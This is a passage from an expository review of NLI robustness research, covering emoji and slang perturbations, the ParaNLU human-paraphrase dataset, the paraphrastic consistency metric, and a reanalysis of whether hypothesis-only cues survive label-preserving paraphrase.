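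Slang lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points, though a small drop in accuracy doesn't mean that few answers changed. Emoji and fillers lowered accuracy more, and Aluguvelly argues that they did so in different ways.

Before a language model processes a sentence, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. ELECTRA-small's vocabulary doesn't include the emoji, so its tokeniser replaced them all with the same "unknown" symbol, and the model never received the words it needed. This happened in 93.6 percent of the emoji items, about three times per item. The fillers reached the model intact, but they never occur in the training data. Aluguvelly calls this second problem distribution shift, meaning that the test data differ from the training data.

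If the two problems are different, they should need different fixes. One was to clean the text first by turning emoji back into words and deleting fillers. The other was to add informal sentences to the training data.

| Model | Repair | Original SNLI | With emoji | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | None | 89.1% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| ELECTRA-small | Cleaning the text | 89.1% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
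| ELECTRA-small | Extra training | 89.4% | 84.7% | 89.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | None | 93.1% | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Cleaning the text | 93.0% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | Extra training | 92.9% | 92.7% | 92.9% |

The emoji results for ELECTRA fit the explanation well. Extra training recovered less than half of the loss, because training cannot restore a word that the tokeniser has discarded. RoBERTa's tokeniser splits emoji into several pieces but loses nothing, and extra training worked as well as cleaning. Emoji therefore seem to be mainly another case of unfamiliar input for RoBERTa.

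The filler results are harder to accept. Aluguvelly reports that the cleaning step removed every filler. If so, the cleaned text should have matched the original, and ELECTRA should have scored about 89 percent again, but it scored 82.4. Either the cleaning missed many fillers or it left other changes in the text. The success of extra training still supports the idea that the model struggled because the fillers were unfamiliar.

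ELECTRA's errors on the filler items leaned towards contradiction, which it predicted for 14 percent of the entailed items and 17 percent of the neutral ones. One of the fillers, "no cap", contains "no", a strong cue for contradiction in SNLI, so the test may sometimes have added a familiar cue. That cue can't explain all the errors, because ELECTRA also predicted contradiction when "deadass" followed "boys play football". Separate error rates for each filler would help show how much the cue contributed.

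### Lost cues and other causes of a changed answer

On checked paraphrases, a good fine-tuned model such as RoBERTa kept its answer about eleven times out of twelve. The cases where its answer changed show that its answers depend partly on wording, but losing a cue is only one of several possible causes.

One MultiNLI item that Hu and colleagues print has the premise "I had rejected it as absurd, nevertheless it persisted". The model correctly labeled the hypothesis "It persisted even after I rejected it as an absurdity" as entailed. When the hypothesis was paraphrased as "It went on even after I turned it down as an absurdity", the model predicted contradiction. The paraphrase no longer shares "persisted" and "rejected" with the premise, which could explain the error if the model relies on word overlap. But the model may equally have processed "turned it down" incorrectly, or the new words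 may have resembled a cue for contradiction.

*MERGE* keeps the overlap between premise and hypothesis the same by replacing a word they share with the same new word in both. This changes the meaning of the sentences without changing the inference. Average accuracy on these variants stayed close to accuracy on the originals, but accuracy dropped considerably when a model received credit for an item only if it got most or all of the variants right. Models can therefore be inconsistent even when the overlap doesn't change.

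The results from Hu and colleagues also limit how much a lost hypothesis cue can explain. When they reworded only the premise, 11.5 percent of the predictions changed, even though the hypothesis kept all its cues. When they reworded only the hypothesis, 15.8 percent changed. The extra four points might come from lost cues, or from hypotheses usually being shorter, so that replacing one important word changes more of the sentence.

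Finding out would require testing a partial-input model on the same paraphrases. For PaRTE, a model trained only on MultiNLI hypotheses could be tested on the original and new versions of the 724 reworded hypotheses. If it did well on the originals and badly on the new versions, the rewording would have removed cues. If the full-input models also lost their right answers mainly on those items, the lost cues would be a likely reason. If the hypothesis-only model did equally well on both versions, the cause would probably be something else.

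None of the three paraphrase tests includes this step. Verma and colleagues note that predictions changed about equally often for entailed and not-entailed items, which they think might mean that PaRTE has no statistical irregularities tied to the labels. But the rates would also be equal if both labels had cues and the rewording removed them equally often. Srikanth and colleagues did run a partial-input model on paraphrases, but on paraphrases written by people.

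## Human paraphrases of reasoning problems: the ParaNLU dataset

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 test items, about eight for each, and called the dataset ParaNLU. Only the target is paraphrased, while the context and the correct label stay the same. If a model gets seven of an item's eight wordings right, its one error is probably due to the wording, whereas a model that gets all eight wrong probably can't solve the problem.

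The items come from two tasks, defeasible NLI and abductive NLI. Both have two possible answers and are about what is likely rather than what definitely follows.

### Defeasible and abductive inference

People who hear that a drinking glass fell will assume it broke, but they will be less sure if they learn it landed on a pile of laundry. An inference that new information can weaken is called defeasible. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) turned such inferences into a task called defeasible NLI, in which a model classifies an update as a strengthener, which makes a hypothesis more likely, or a weakener, which makes it less likely.

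In one item, the premise is "A woman in shorts throwing a bowling ball down a bowling alley" and the hypothesis is "A woman is getting a strike!" The update, "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first", is a weakener.

The dataset has three parts. The first uses neutral pairs from SNLI. The second uses ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. The third uses social norms, such as helping your family with funeral expenses, and has no premises. Crowd workers wrote a strengthener and a weakener for each hypothesis, so, like SNLI's workers, they knew the label before writing each sentence.

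Abductive reasoning means finding the most plausible explanation for something. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues took the first and last sentences of five-sentence stories and asked workers what had happened in between. Other workers changed up to five words of each answer to make it implausible. A model receives the two story sentences and two hypotheses and has to choose the more plausible one.

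For example, George decides to buy a TV, and it turns out just as he'd hoped. One hypothesis is "The TV had a cracked screen." The correct one is "Upon taking it home and unpacking it, he placed it where he wanted it."

To avoid artifacts, Bhagavatula and colleagues collected several hypotheses of each kind for every story and kept a pair that was hard for BERT to distinguish. This filtering lowered BERT's accuracy from 88 to 69 percent, while people scored 91 percent. Srikanth and colleagues wanted easy items as well as difficult ones, so they had to ask for the items the filter had removed.

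### Label-preserving paraphrases

The target is the update in defeasible NLI and the pair of hypotheses in abductive NLI. Srikanth and colleagues call a new version of the target a label-preserving paraphrase if it meets three conditions:

1. The correct label is the same as before.
2. The new version doesn't contradict anything in the context.
3. It still fits the situation that the original item describes.

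One premise is "A man stands in front of a cashier and kiosk at a grocery store", and its hypothesis is "He is smiling". The update "The man got a discount" is a strengthener because people like saving money. A possible paraphrase is "The man saved 10% with a coupon". It meets the first condition because saving 10% is also a reason to smile, the second because nothing about the cashier or the store rules out a coupon, and the third because the man is still paying less than the usual price.

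The two updates don't mean the same thing, though, because a discount can be larger than 10 percent and doesn't require a coupon. A mutual-entailment filter like the one Arakelyan and colleagues used would therefore reject this paraphrase.

The first condition rules out some rewordings that look close to the original. One hypothesis is that it's okay to cancel a job interview, and the update "You are too lazy to get out of bed" weakens it. A worker reworded this as "You're feeling sick and can't make yourself rise from bed." The person is still in bed, but illness is a good reason to cancel, so the reworded update strengthens the hypothesis.

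The third condition is more a matter of judgement. In the story about George, Srikanth and colleagues accepted a version in which he mounts the TV on the wall, although the original doesn't mention a wall. They rejected one in which he comes home and drinks a cup of coffee. In another item, two men carrying skateboards adjust their wheels as they walk, which suggests they are going to the skate park. One worker's paraphrase had them re-wax their boards instead. The paraphrase would probably still be a strengthener, but Srikanth and colleagues rejected it, presumably because waxing a board is a different activity from adjusting its wheels.

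The loose definition allows paraphrases like those a different writer might have produced for the original dataset, though it also makes errors harder to interpret. Srikanth and colleagues assume that knowledge of language and knowledge of the world are separable, and they want to change only the language. But to solve the new version of the discount item, a model has to know what coupons do, which is arguably knowledge of the world. The researchers accept that some paraphrases fall between the two.

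### Choosing the items

Srikanth and colleagues took 250 items from abductive NLI and 250 from each part of the defeasible dataset. They sampled in two steps because most items in a random sample would have been easy for good models.

They first used AFLite, the filtering procedure described earlier, to divide the items into easy and difficult ones. AFLite trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and treats an item as easy if most of them predict its label correctly. They then drew half of each sample from the easy items and half from the difficult ones.

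They then trained a RoBERTa model on separate items and recorded the probability it gave each candidate's correct label. They divided the probability scale into ten equal bands and drew about the same number of items from each. The sample therefore ranges from items that RoBERTa confidently got wrong to items that it confidently got right.

As a result, RoBERTa gets only about half of the original items right, far fewer than on the full test sets. To estimate how a model would score on an ordinary test set, Srikanth and colleagues weight the items so that the model's confidence has the same distribution as on that test set. Suppose RoBERTa is at least 90 percent confident in the correct label on 70 percent of the test set. Only about 10 percent of the sample is in that range, so each of those items would count seven times. All the per-model scores below are weighted this way.

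The correction makes the estimates less precise. RoBERTa is right on more than four fifths of the full test sets, so most of the weight probably goes to a few dozen of the 250 items. Differences of two or three points between models may therefore be due to chance.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

For each item, three Mechanical Turk workers each wrote three paraphrases of every target sentence. They could see the context, but Srikanth and colleagues didn't present the items as reasoning problems. Workers saw the abductive items as short stories with a middle sentence to rewrite, and the defeasible items as scenarios with evidence for or against something. While a worker typed, the page showed the Jaccard similarity between the new sentence and the original, to encourage different wording.

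One author checked every paraphrase in its context. Nine paraphrases for each of the 1,000 items would have made 9,000, but about one in seven didn't reach the final dataset. A second author and two outside annotators also judged a sample of 100, and agreement among the four judges was high (Fleiss' kappa = 0.81).

That figure measures agreement on whether a paraphrase was admissible, not whether people who see a paraphrased item for the first time would choose the intended label. They might not always do so, because people don't always agree with the labels of the original items. When Rudinger and colleagues showed the SNLI-based updates to new workers, the workers recognised 90 percent of the strengtheners but only 77 percent of the weakeners. Srikanth and colleagues give no consistency score for people, so we don't know how close a careful reader would come to perfect consistency.

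### Measuring consistency

Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency, P_C, as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same item both right or both wrong. They calculate it from θ, the model's accuracy within one group of paraphrases.

If we pick a paraphrase at random from a group, the model is right with probability θ. If we pick twice, it is right both times with probability θ² and wrong both times with probability (1 − θ)². P_C is the sum of these, averaged over all groups (E stands for the average):

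P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

Since (1 − θ)² = 1 − 2θ + θ², the sum for a single group is 1 − 2θ + 2θ², so

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

The term θ(1 − θ) is the probability that the model is right on the first pick and wrong on the second. The factor of 2 is there because the error could also come first.

Accuracy doesn't determine P_C. Here are three models that each answer 80 percent of the paraphrases in ten equally large groups correctly:

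| Accuracy within the ten groups | Overall accuracy | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight groups at 1, two at 0 | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Five groups at 1, five at 0.6 | 80% | 0.76 | 75% |
| All ten groups at 0.8 | 80% | 0.68 | 100% |

The first model always gets the same result on different versions of a problem, so its errors don't depend on wording. It can't solve two of the ten problems. The third model can solve every problem in some wordings but fails on one wording in five. For this model, θ² is 0.64 and (1 − θ)² is 0.04, which add up to 0.68.

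The last column uses a standard rule for splitting variance. If we score right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the total variance is A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy, or 0.16 for all three models. Part of this is variance within groups, which comes from wording and averages E[θ(1 − θ)]. The rest is variance between groups, which arises because some problems are harder than others. For the second model, half of the groups have a within-group variance of 0 and half have 0.24. The average is 0.12, which is three quarters of the total.

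This share is useful for comparing models with different accuracies, because high accuracy raises the minimum possible P_C. For a model with accuracy A, that minimum is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 0.50 when A is 0.5 and 0.82 when A is 0.9.

Like the flip rate, P_C can mislead when read on its own. A model that always answers "strengthener" has a θ of 1 in the strengthener groups and 0 in the weakener groups, so its P_C is 1. Srikanth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting P_C together with accuracy.

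With only two labels, "both right or both wrong" is the same as "the same answer both times". P_C therefore doesn't depend on whether the original label was correct. If the label is wrong, a model that understands every paraphrase will be marked wrong on all of them but still count as consistent.

The formula makes models look slightly more consistent than they are, because the two picks can be the same paraphrase. In a group of five with four right answers, only six of the ten pairs of different paraphrases match, so consistency is 0.60 rather than the formula's 0.68. The effect is smaller with about eight paraphrases in a group, where a P_C of 90 percent would fall to a little under 89 percent.

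### Consistency by model

Srikanth and colleagues tested a bag-of-words classifier and a BiLSTM, neither of them a pre-trained language model. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and the newer DeBERTa-v3-large, and prompted Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, with 36 examples. The unified RoBERTa trained on all three defeasible datasets at once. These are the corrected P_C scores, in percent:

| Model | Abductive | Defeasible: SNLI | Defeasible: ATOMIC | Defeasible: social norms |
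|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| BiLSTM | 100 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 91.9 |
| Unified RoBERTa | – | 88.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| DeBERTa | 79.7 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 79.1 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 90.9 |

The two models that scored 100 were about 52 percent accurate and had almost certainly learned to give the same answer every time. Curie was right on only 51 to 53 percent of the paraphrases, so its scores are also less impressive than they look, although Srikanth and colleagues call them competitive with the fine-tuned RoBERTa's. A model with chance accuracy can be this consistent only by giving the same answer to most wordings of a problem, whether or not that answer is correct.

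RoBERTa's scores are more informative because it was right on 78 to 88 percent of the paraphrases. Its accuracy and P_C imply that wording accounts for about 38 percent of the variance on each of the three defeasible datasets and 45 percent on the abductive one.

We can also estimate how often a different wording would have corrected a wrong answer. On the SNLI-based items, RoBERTa's P_C of 90.1 percent means that for two randomly picked paraphrases of the same problem, it gets one right and the other wrong 9.9 percent of the time. The first paraphrase is the wrong one in half of these cases, or about 5 percent of all pairs. Since RoBERTa is wrong on 15.4 percent of the paraphrases, another wording would have corrected about a third of its errors. By the same calculation, it would have made about 6 percent of its right answers wrong. On PaRTE's machine paraphrases, a RoBERTa model lost a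 similar share of its right answers but corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones.

It is less clear whether RoBERTa is more consistent than DeBERTa. DeBERTa does better on all four full test sets, and before the correction it also had the higher P_C on all four datasets. The correction reverses the order on three of them. This may be because Srikanth and colleagues chose the items by RoBERTa's confidence. Without the correction, the sample contains too many items on which RoBERTa has low confidence, which lowers its score. The correction fixes this for RoBERTa, but even among the items on which DeBERTa is confident, the sample still has too many that were hard for a similar model.

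### Human and machine paraphrases

To compare human paraphrases with automatic ones, Srikanth and colleagues had two programs paraphrase the same 1,000 items. One has settings that control how much the wording, grammar and meaning may differ from the original. The other was GPT-3, which received ten human paraphrases as examples. Neither program received the context. The author who checked the human paraphrases also checked these, and 7,295 paraphrased items passed.

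RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine paraphrases than on the human ones in three of the four datasets, the exception being social norms. A likely reason is that the programs changed less. In this table, the first number in each cell is for human paraphrases and the second for machine paraphrases:

| Dataset | Difference in words | Difference in grammar | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
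| Abductive | 35.3 / 25.0 | 26.8 / 20.3 | 64.0 / 74.3 |
| Defeasible: SNLI | 34.4 / 24.1 | 24.6 / 18.5 | 67.4 / 76.3 |
| Defeasible: ATOMIC | 36.9 / 30.4 | 22.4 / 19.2 | 58.7 / 66.7 |
| Defeasible: social norms | 40.0 / 30.8 | 24.5 / 22.2 | 60.1 / 70.1 |

The first measure counts the character changes needed to turn one sentence's words into the other's, ignoring word order. The second compares the upper levels of the two sentences' grammatical trees. The third is the score that a model trained to judge similarity in meaning gives the pair.

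Srikanth and colleagues conclude that tests based only on machine paraphrases can be misleading. This seems right, and it suggests that such tests would have found more changed answers if people had written the paraphrases. But people also changed the meaning more than the programs did, so some of the extra inconsistency may come from paraphrases that pose a slightly different problem rather than from difficult wording.

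Distance alone doesn't explain the results on social norms. There too, the human paraphrases were further from the originals in words, grammar and meaning, yet RoBERTa was no less consistent on them. Srikanth and colleagues point out that these items have no premise, so the writers had less context to draw on. In the other datasets, a writer could use the context to find a new way of making the same point, as with the coupon in the grocery store. Models may have trouble with these context-dependent rewordings rather than with unusual words.

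### More pretraining and more fine-tuning

Models like RoBERTa are first pretrained to predict missing words in a large amount of ordinary text, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task. Srikanth and colleagues varied the amount of data in each stage and found opposite effects on consistency.

Among five RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens of text and fine-tuned on the same examples, accuracy and P_C both rose with every increase in pretraining data. Up to 100 million tokens, P_C rose faster than accuracy alone would explain, and the share of variance due to wording fell. From 100 million to about 30 billion tokens, that share stayed about the same, so the later gains in P_C are roughly what one would expect from higher accuracy.

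For each defeasible dataset, fully pretrained RoBERTa-large models were fine-tuned on 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, but P_C fell.

The models trained on 5 percent of the examples or less gave the same answer to every item, so their P_C was nearly 100 percent and their accuracy was about 50 percent. Any model that starts to tell strengtheners from weakeners has to stop giving the same answer every time, and unless it learns the task perfectly, it will sometimes treat two paraphrases differently. The fall in P_C therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning damages an understanding of paraphrase that the model already had.

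It does show that tens of thousands of labelled examples, each in a single wording, don't make a model fully consistent. The unified RoBERTa is further evidence, since it trained on more examples than any of the separate models but was no more consistent. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that P_C might rise again with still more data or with paraphrases in the training examples.

### Newer models

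All the models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published P_C scores on ParaNLU for newer ones. The closest work is *NLI under the Microscope*, a follow-up by two of the same authors, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025). They applied the P_C formula to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models on the SNLI-based defeasible items, but grouped the items by the fact at issue instead of by paraphrase.

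They split each hypothesis into simple facts and identified the one that the update affects most. For example, two items both depend on whether some people are tall. In one, the people are on a hiking trail and "Their long legs step across several logs at once." In the other, two men working in front of a train can easily touch its top. All the models recognised the second update as evidence of height, but several missed the first. The 1,761 items formed 349 groups, and the score is the probability that a model gets two items from the same group both right or both wrong.

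| Model | Accuracy | Consistency on items about the same fact | Expected if the shared fact made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.1% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0% | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.4% | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5% | 75.8% | 75.9% |

The last column is a rough check that isn't in the paper. It assumes that every group has five items, about the average, and that each model's errors fall on items at random. The results match the published scores very closely, so those scores contain little information beyond accuracy. A model that gets one item about a fact right is apparently not much more likely to get another item about the same fact right.

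RoBERTa's P_C on ParaNLU's SNLI-based items is 90.1 percent. It would be about 77 percent if the model's errors were random in the same way, so RoBERTa's success on one paraphrase of an item is a good, though imperfect, guide to its success on another.

Other researchers have tested newer models on paraphrases, but with different tasks and measures. *RoParQ* (2025) tests models such as Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions. It scores each model by how much its accuracy varies across paraphrases, and each extra point means half as much variation.

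Faghih and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, paraphrasing turned 4.4 percent of GPT-4.1's right answers into wrong ones, compared with 21.5 percent of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4.1 was also about twice as accurate on the original questions (94.4 versus 44.8 percent), so the difference doesn't show that it handles paraphrase better than we would expect from its accuracy.

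## Whether the cues survive paraphrase

Testing whether rewording removes cues requires running a partial-input model on the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues did this for the three defeasible parts of ParaNLU, where the target is a single sentence, the update. They left out the abductive part because Bhagavatula and colleagues had already filtered that dataset to weaken its artifacts.

### How much the update alone gives away

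Rudinger and colleagues had measured the cues when they published the defeasible dataset in 2020. They trained RoBERTa-base on different parts of each item and tested it on the full test sets:

| Input | SNLI | ATOMIC | Social norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority class) | 50.3% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| Update | 65.1% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Hypothesis and update | 79.7% | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| Premise, hypothesis and update | 81.6% | 78.3% | – |
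| People | 83.6% | 78.2% | 87.6% |

A model that sees only the update scores 15 to 20 points above the majority-class baseline. Srikanth and Rudinger trained the same kind of model in 2022 and also got 65 percent on the SNLI-based items.

The premise adds very little once a model has the hypothesis and the update, but Rudinger and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't imply a flaw in the dataset. In the textbook example, the premise "Tweety is a bird" supports the hypothesis "Tweety flies", and the update "Tweety is a penguin" defeats that hypothesis even without the premise. The hypothesis matters more, because the same update would strengthen "Tweety swims". A model that has only the update should therefore have to guess.

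### The update-only model on paraphrases

Srikanth and colleagues ran the same experiment on each dataset:

1. They trained a RoBERTa-large model on updates alone, with the same settings as their full-input RoBERTa.
2. They ran it on ParaNLU's 250 original updates. Items it labelled correctly went into a "cue likely" group and the rest into a "cue unlikely" group.
3. They measured its accuracy on the paraphrases of each group.
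4. They measured the accuracy and consistency of the full-input RoBERTa on the same two groups.

They accept that the sorting is rough, because the model will get some items right without a cue, but expect the strongest cues to end up in the first group. These are the results for the update-only model. As with the consistency scores, "corrected" means weighted to resemble an ordinary test set.

| Dataset | Group | Originals | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, corrected |
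|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Cue likely | 100% | 81.8% | 54.6% |
| SNLI | Cue unlikely | 0% | 20.7% | 6.9% |
| ATOMIC | Cue likely | 100% | 77.6% | 53.9% |
| ATOMIC | Cue unlikely | 0% | 21.3% | 8.3% |
| Social norms | Cue likely | 100% | 77.2% | 58.9% |
| Social norms | Cue unlikely | 0% | 28.8% | 8.4% |

Srikanth and colleagues rely on the corrected figures, which show accuracy falling from 100 percent to between 54 and 59 percent on examples likely to contain a cue. Guessing would give 50 percent. They conclude that most of the artifacts a partial-input model can detect do not carry over to paraphrases that keep the same label. If so, people could remove most of the artifacts from a test set by rewording it.

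### Why most of the cues probably did survive

The starting scores of 100 and 0 come from the sorting. Suppose a program answers by tossing a coin, and we sort the items by whether its answers were right. If it tosses again, its accuracy drops from 100 to about 50 percent in the first group and rises from 0 to about 50 percent in the second, although it never used a cue. Accuracy in the first group is therefore bound to drop somewhat, so we need to look at the second group as well.

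The results for the second group don't fit the published conclusion. If paraphrasing had removed the cues, the update-only model would have been guessing, and it would have been right about half the time in both groups. But in the second group it was right on only 21 to 29 percent of the paraphrases, even before the correction. With two labels, a model that gets both the original and the paraphrase wrong has given the same answer twice. So the model kept its answer on 71 to 79 percent of the paraphrases in the second group, and on 77 to 82 percent in the first. Most of what it was responding to must have survived the paraphrasing.

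The corrected figures are even stranger. If they are right, the model kept 93 percent of its wrong answers on the SNLI-based items but only 55 percent of its right ones. It is hard to think of a kind of rewording that would cause this.

A likelier explanation is that each corrected figure is the group's contribution to accuracy on the whole test set, not the accuracy within that group. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Srikanth and colleagues don't say it. Their correction weights each band of model confidence by its share of the ordinary test set. With two labels, a model is right when it gives the correct label a probability above one half. So if the correction uses the update-only model's own confidence, all the items in the first group are in the top five of the ten bands, and all those in the second are in the bottom five. Each group's empty bands then count as zeros,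 unless the weights are rescaled within the group.

Suppose a test set has 100 items and the model solves 65 of them from the update. If it is right on 82 percent of the paraphrases of those 65 items and 21 percent of the paraphrases of the other 35, the two groups contribute 53 and 7 points to its overall accuracy. The published figures for the SNLI-based items are 54.6 and 6.9.

The next table repeats this calculation for all three datasets, using the 2020 accuracies for the size of the groups:

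| Dataset | Cue likely: calculated / published | Cue unlikely: calculated / published | Sum of published figures | Update-only accuracy in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 53.3 / 54.6 | 7.2 / 6.9 | 61.5% | 65.1% |
| ATOMIC | 50.6 / 53.9 | 7.4 / 8.3 | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Social norms | 55.3 / 58.9 | 8.2 / 8.4 | 67.3% | 71.6% |

The calculated and published figures differ by at most four points. If the published figures are contributions, they add up to the accuracy the update-only model would have on a reworded test set. This sum is only three to four points below the model's accuracy on the original wording.

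We can express this as a retained share, R, the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains after a change to the input:

R = 100 × (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

For the SNLI-based items, R is 100 × (61.5 − 50) / (65.1 − 50), or 76 percent. It is 80 percent for each of the other two datasets. By this measure, about four fifths of the signal in the updates survived paraphrasing.

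The figure is uncertain because the "before" accuracies come from a smaller model with a different training split. If RoBERTa-large got 70 percent of the original SNLI-based updates right, R would be only 58 percent.

The same formula would also produce the full-input model's corrected scores, which are between 78 and 91 percent in every group, even though the scores for the two groups add up to far more than 100 and so don't look like contributions. An item that the update-only model solves can be in any of the full-input model's ten confidence bands, so no band is likely to be empty and the weights already add up to about 1. The code that Srikanth and colleagues released could settle the question.

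A rough check is also possible without the correction or the 2020 baselines. The full-input RoBERTa got 51.2 percent of all the original SNLI-based items right, with 54.3 percent in the first group and 45.5 percent in the second. These percentages are consistent only if the groups have 162 and 88 items. The update-only model therefore solved 65 percent of the originals, and its uncorrected accuracy on all the paraphrases was about 60 percent. By the same method, its accuracy fell from about 57 to 54 percent on ATOMIC and stayed at about 55 percent on social norms.

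These numbers give an R of about 70 percent for SNLI, 50 percent for ATOMIC and 100 percent for social norms. The last two mean little, because the model started only five to eight points above chance and there are only 250 items. Still, none of the three datasets shows the collapse that the corrected figures suggest.

### What kind of cue survives rewording

If most of the cues survived paraphrase, they are probably in what the updates say rather than in particular words. Rudinger and colleagues told their workers not to rephrase the hypothesis or simply negate it, which ruled out the easiest way to write a weakener. Workers had to think of a reason instead, and reasons for and against something tend to differ in content.

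In one item, PersonX stops eating fast food and the hypothesis is that others think better of PersonX. The update "PersonX's high school friends think this is strange" counts against the hypothesis. A model could guess this from the friends' disapproval, which remains in the paraphrase "This was considered weird by PersonX's friends from high school." Similarly, "You are too lazy to get out of bed" became "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed", and both are unflattering. RoBERTa was pretrained on a lot of ordinary text, so it can probably treat "strange" and "weird" alike. Srikanth and colleagues don't examine which cues their model used, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the earlier example of "favorite", where a reworded claim about someone's taste still points to neutral.

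Translation is a more drastic rewording because it replaces nearly every word. The test items of *AmericasNLI* (2021) are translations of English ones into Indigenous languages of the Americas, and hypothesis-only models mostly beat chance on them. The best model, which was trained on machine-translated data, averaged 44.2 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. This suggests that the content of the hypotheses still helps predict the label after translation. But because the model could learn new cue words in each language, its score does not show that a model trained on one wording can use the cues in another.

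No published study seems to have tested a hypothesis-only model on label-preserving paraphrases of SNLI itself. Nguyen (2023, *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*) instead reworded the training hypotheses automatically, for example by replacing words with synonyms, and added them to the original data. A hypothesis-only ELECTRA-small had an accuracy of 69.4 percent without the additions and between 68.2 and 69.6 percent with them. Nguyen interprets the largest decrease, 1.1 points, as a reduction in bias. The decrease seems too small to be strong evidence, and the model could still learn all the original cues because the original hypotheses stayed in the training data.

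Kaushik and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on edited SNLI items. It scored 69 percent on the original items and did worse than a blind baseline on the edited ones. However, their edits change the label. Half of them change only the premise, so a hypothesis-only model that was right before the edit must be wrong afterwards. The result shows that such edits make cues misleading, but not what happens to cues when the label stays the same.

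An undated project page, *Shortcut Learning in NLI*, comes closest to the missing test. It reports that a hypothesis-only BERT's accuracy fell from 70.9 percent on SNLI to 44.4 percent on 1,235 paraphrased items. The full-input BERT also lost 21 points, far more than RoBERTa lost on checked paraphrases, and the page doesn't describe how its paraphrases were written or checked. Many of them may have changed the correct label, so the results justify running the experiment properly but support little else.

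### Consistency with and without a likely cue

Srikanth and colleagues also asked whether a full-input model gives different answers to different paraphrases because it relies on a cue that only some of them contain. If this were the whole explanation, the model should be inconsistent only on items with cues.

These are the full-input RoBERTa's results for the same two groups. Each cell gives the uncorrected figure and then the corrected one, except in the last column, which is calculated from the corrected figures and isn't in the paper.

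| Dataset | Group | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on paraphrases | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Cue likely | 54.3% | 56.6 / 85.8% | 74.7 / 91.4% | 35% |
| SNLI | Cue unlikely | 45.5% | 48.8 / 79.6% | 75.1 / 84.0% | 49% |
| ATOMIC | Cue likely | 55.6% | 58.3 / 78.0% | 76.4 / 87.4% | 37% |
| ATOMIC | Cue unlikely | 50.9% | 49.9 / 79.2% | 75.9 / 86.5% | 41% |
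| Social norms | Cue likely | 52.9% | 55.5 / 85.8% | 73.9 / 90.9% | 37% |
| Social norms | Cue unlikely | 50.0% | 58.7 / 90.7% | 74.7 / 93.5% | 39% |

The model is inconsistent in both groups. On the SNLI-based items, the corrected P_C is seven points lower where a cue is unlikely, partly because accuracy is also lower there. In the last column, which adjusts for accuracy, wording still matters at least as much where the update-only model failed as where it succeeded. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that artifacts can't explain all of the inconsistency.

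That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. It depends on the assumption that a full-input model can't rely on shallow signals in the second group. Yet the update-only model gave the same wrong answer to most of the paraphrases in that group, which suggests that many of those updates contain cues that point to the wrong label. A full-input model could be inconsistent on such an item because some wordings mislead it more than others. A better comparison group would be items on which the update-only model is close to 50 percent confident, since their updates favor neither label.

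### How much accuracy each model loses

Researchers often treat a drop in accuracy on reworded items as a sign that a model was relying on the original wording. ParaNLU shows why this is risky. Srikanth and colleagues give each model's accuracy on the full original test set and its corrected accuracy on the paraphrases:

| Model | Abductive | SNLI | ATOMIC | Social norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.4 → 52.4 (0) | 55.7 → 52.6 (−3.1) | 53.6 → 53.2 (−0.4) | 61.8 → 54.9 (−6.9) |
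| BiLSTM | 51.6 → 51.6 (0) | 68.0 → 60.4 (−7.6) | 67.4 → 61.1 (−6.3) | 72.0 → 59.7 (−12.3) |
| RoBERTa | 83.5 → 81.5 (−2.0) | 86.7 → 84.6 (−2.1) | 82.6 → 77.9 (−4.7) | 90.9 → 87.8 (−3.1) |
| DeBERTa | 90.6 → 77.3 (−13.3) | 91.2 → 80.5 (−10.7) | 88.1 → 81.8 (−6.3) | 94.1 → 78.6 (−15.5) |

The size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model relies on cues. By that measure, DeBERTa would rely on them most, since it loses as much as the BiLSTM on ATOMIC and more on the other three datasets, although it is by far the more capable model. The bag-of-words model would appear to be one of the least reliant, although it can do little except respond to words and short phrases. Its drop is small because its score was already low before the paraphrase.

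The models rank differently when compared by the share of above-chance accuracy they keep after paraphrase. DeBERTa keeps a larger share than the BiLSTM on social norms (65 against 44 percent), the SNLI-based items (74 against 58) and ATOMIC (83 against 64). This comparison seems more sensible, but it still doesn't show whether the lost accuracy depended on cues.

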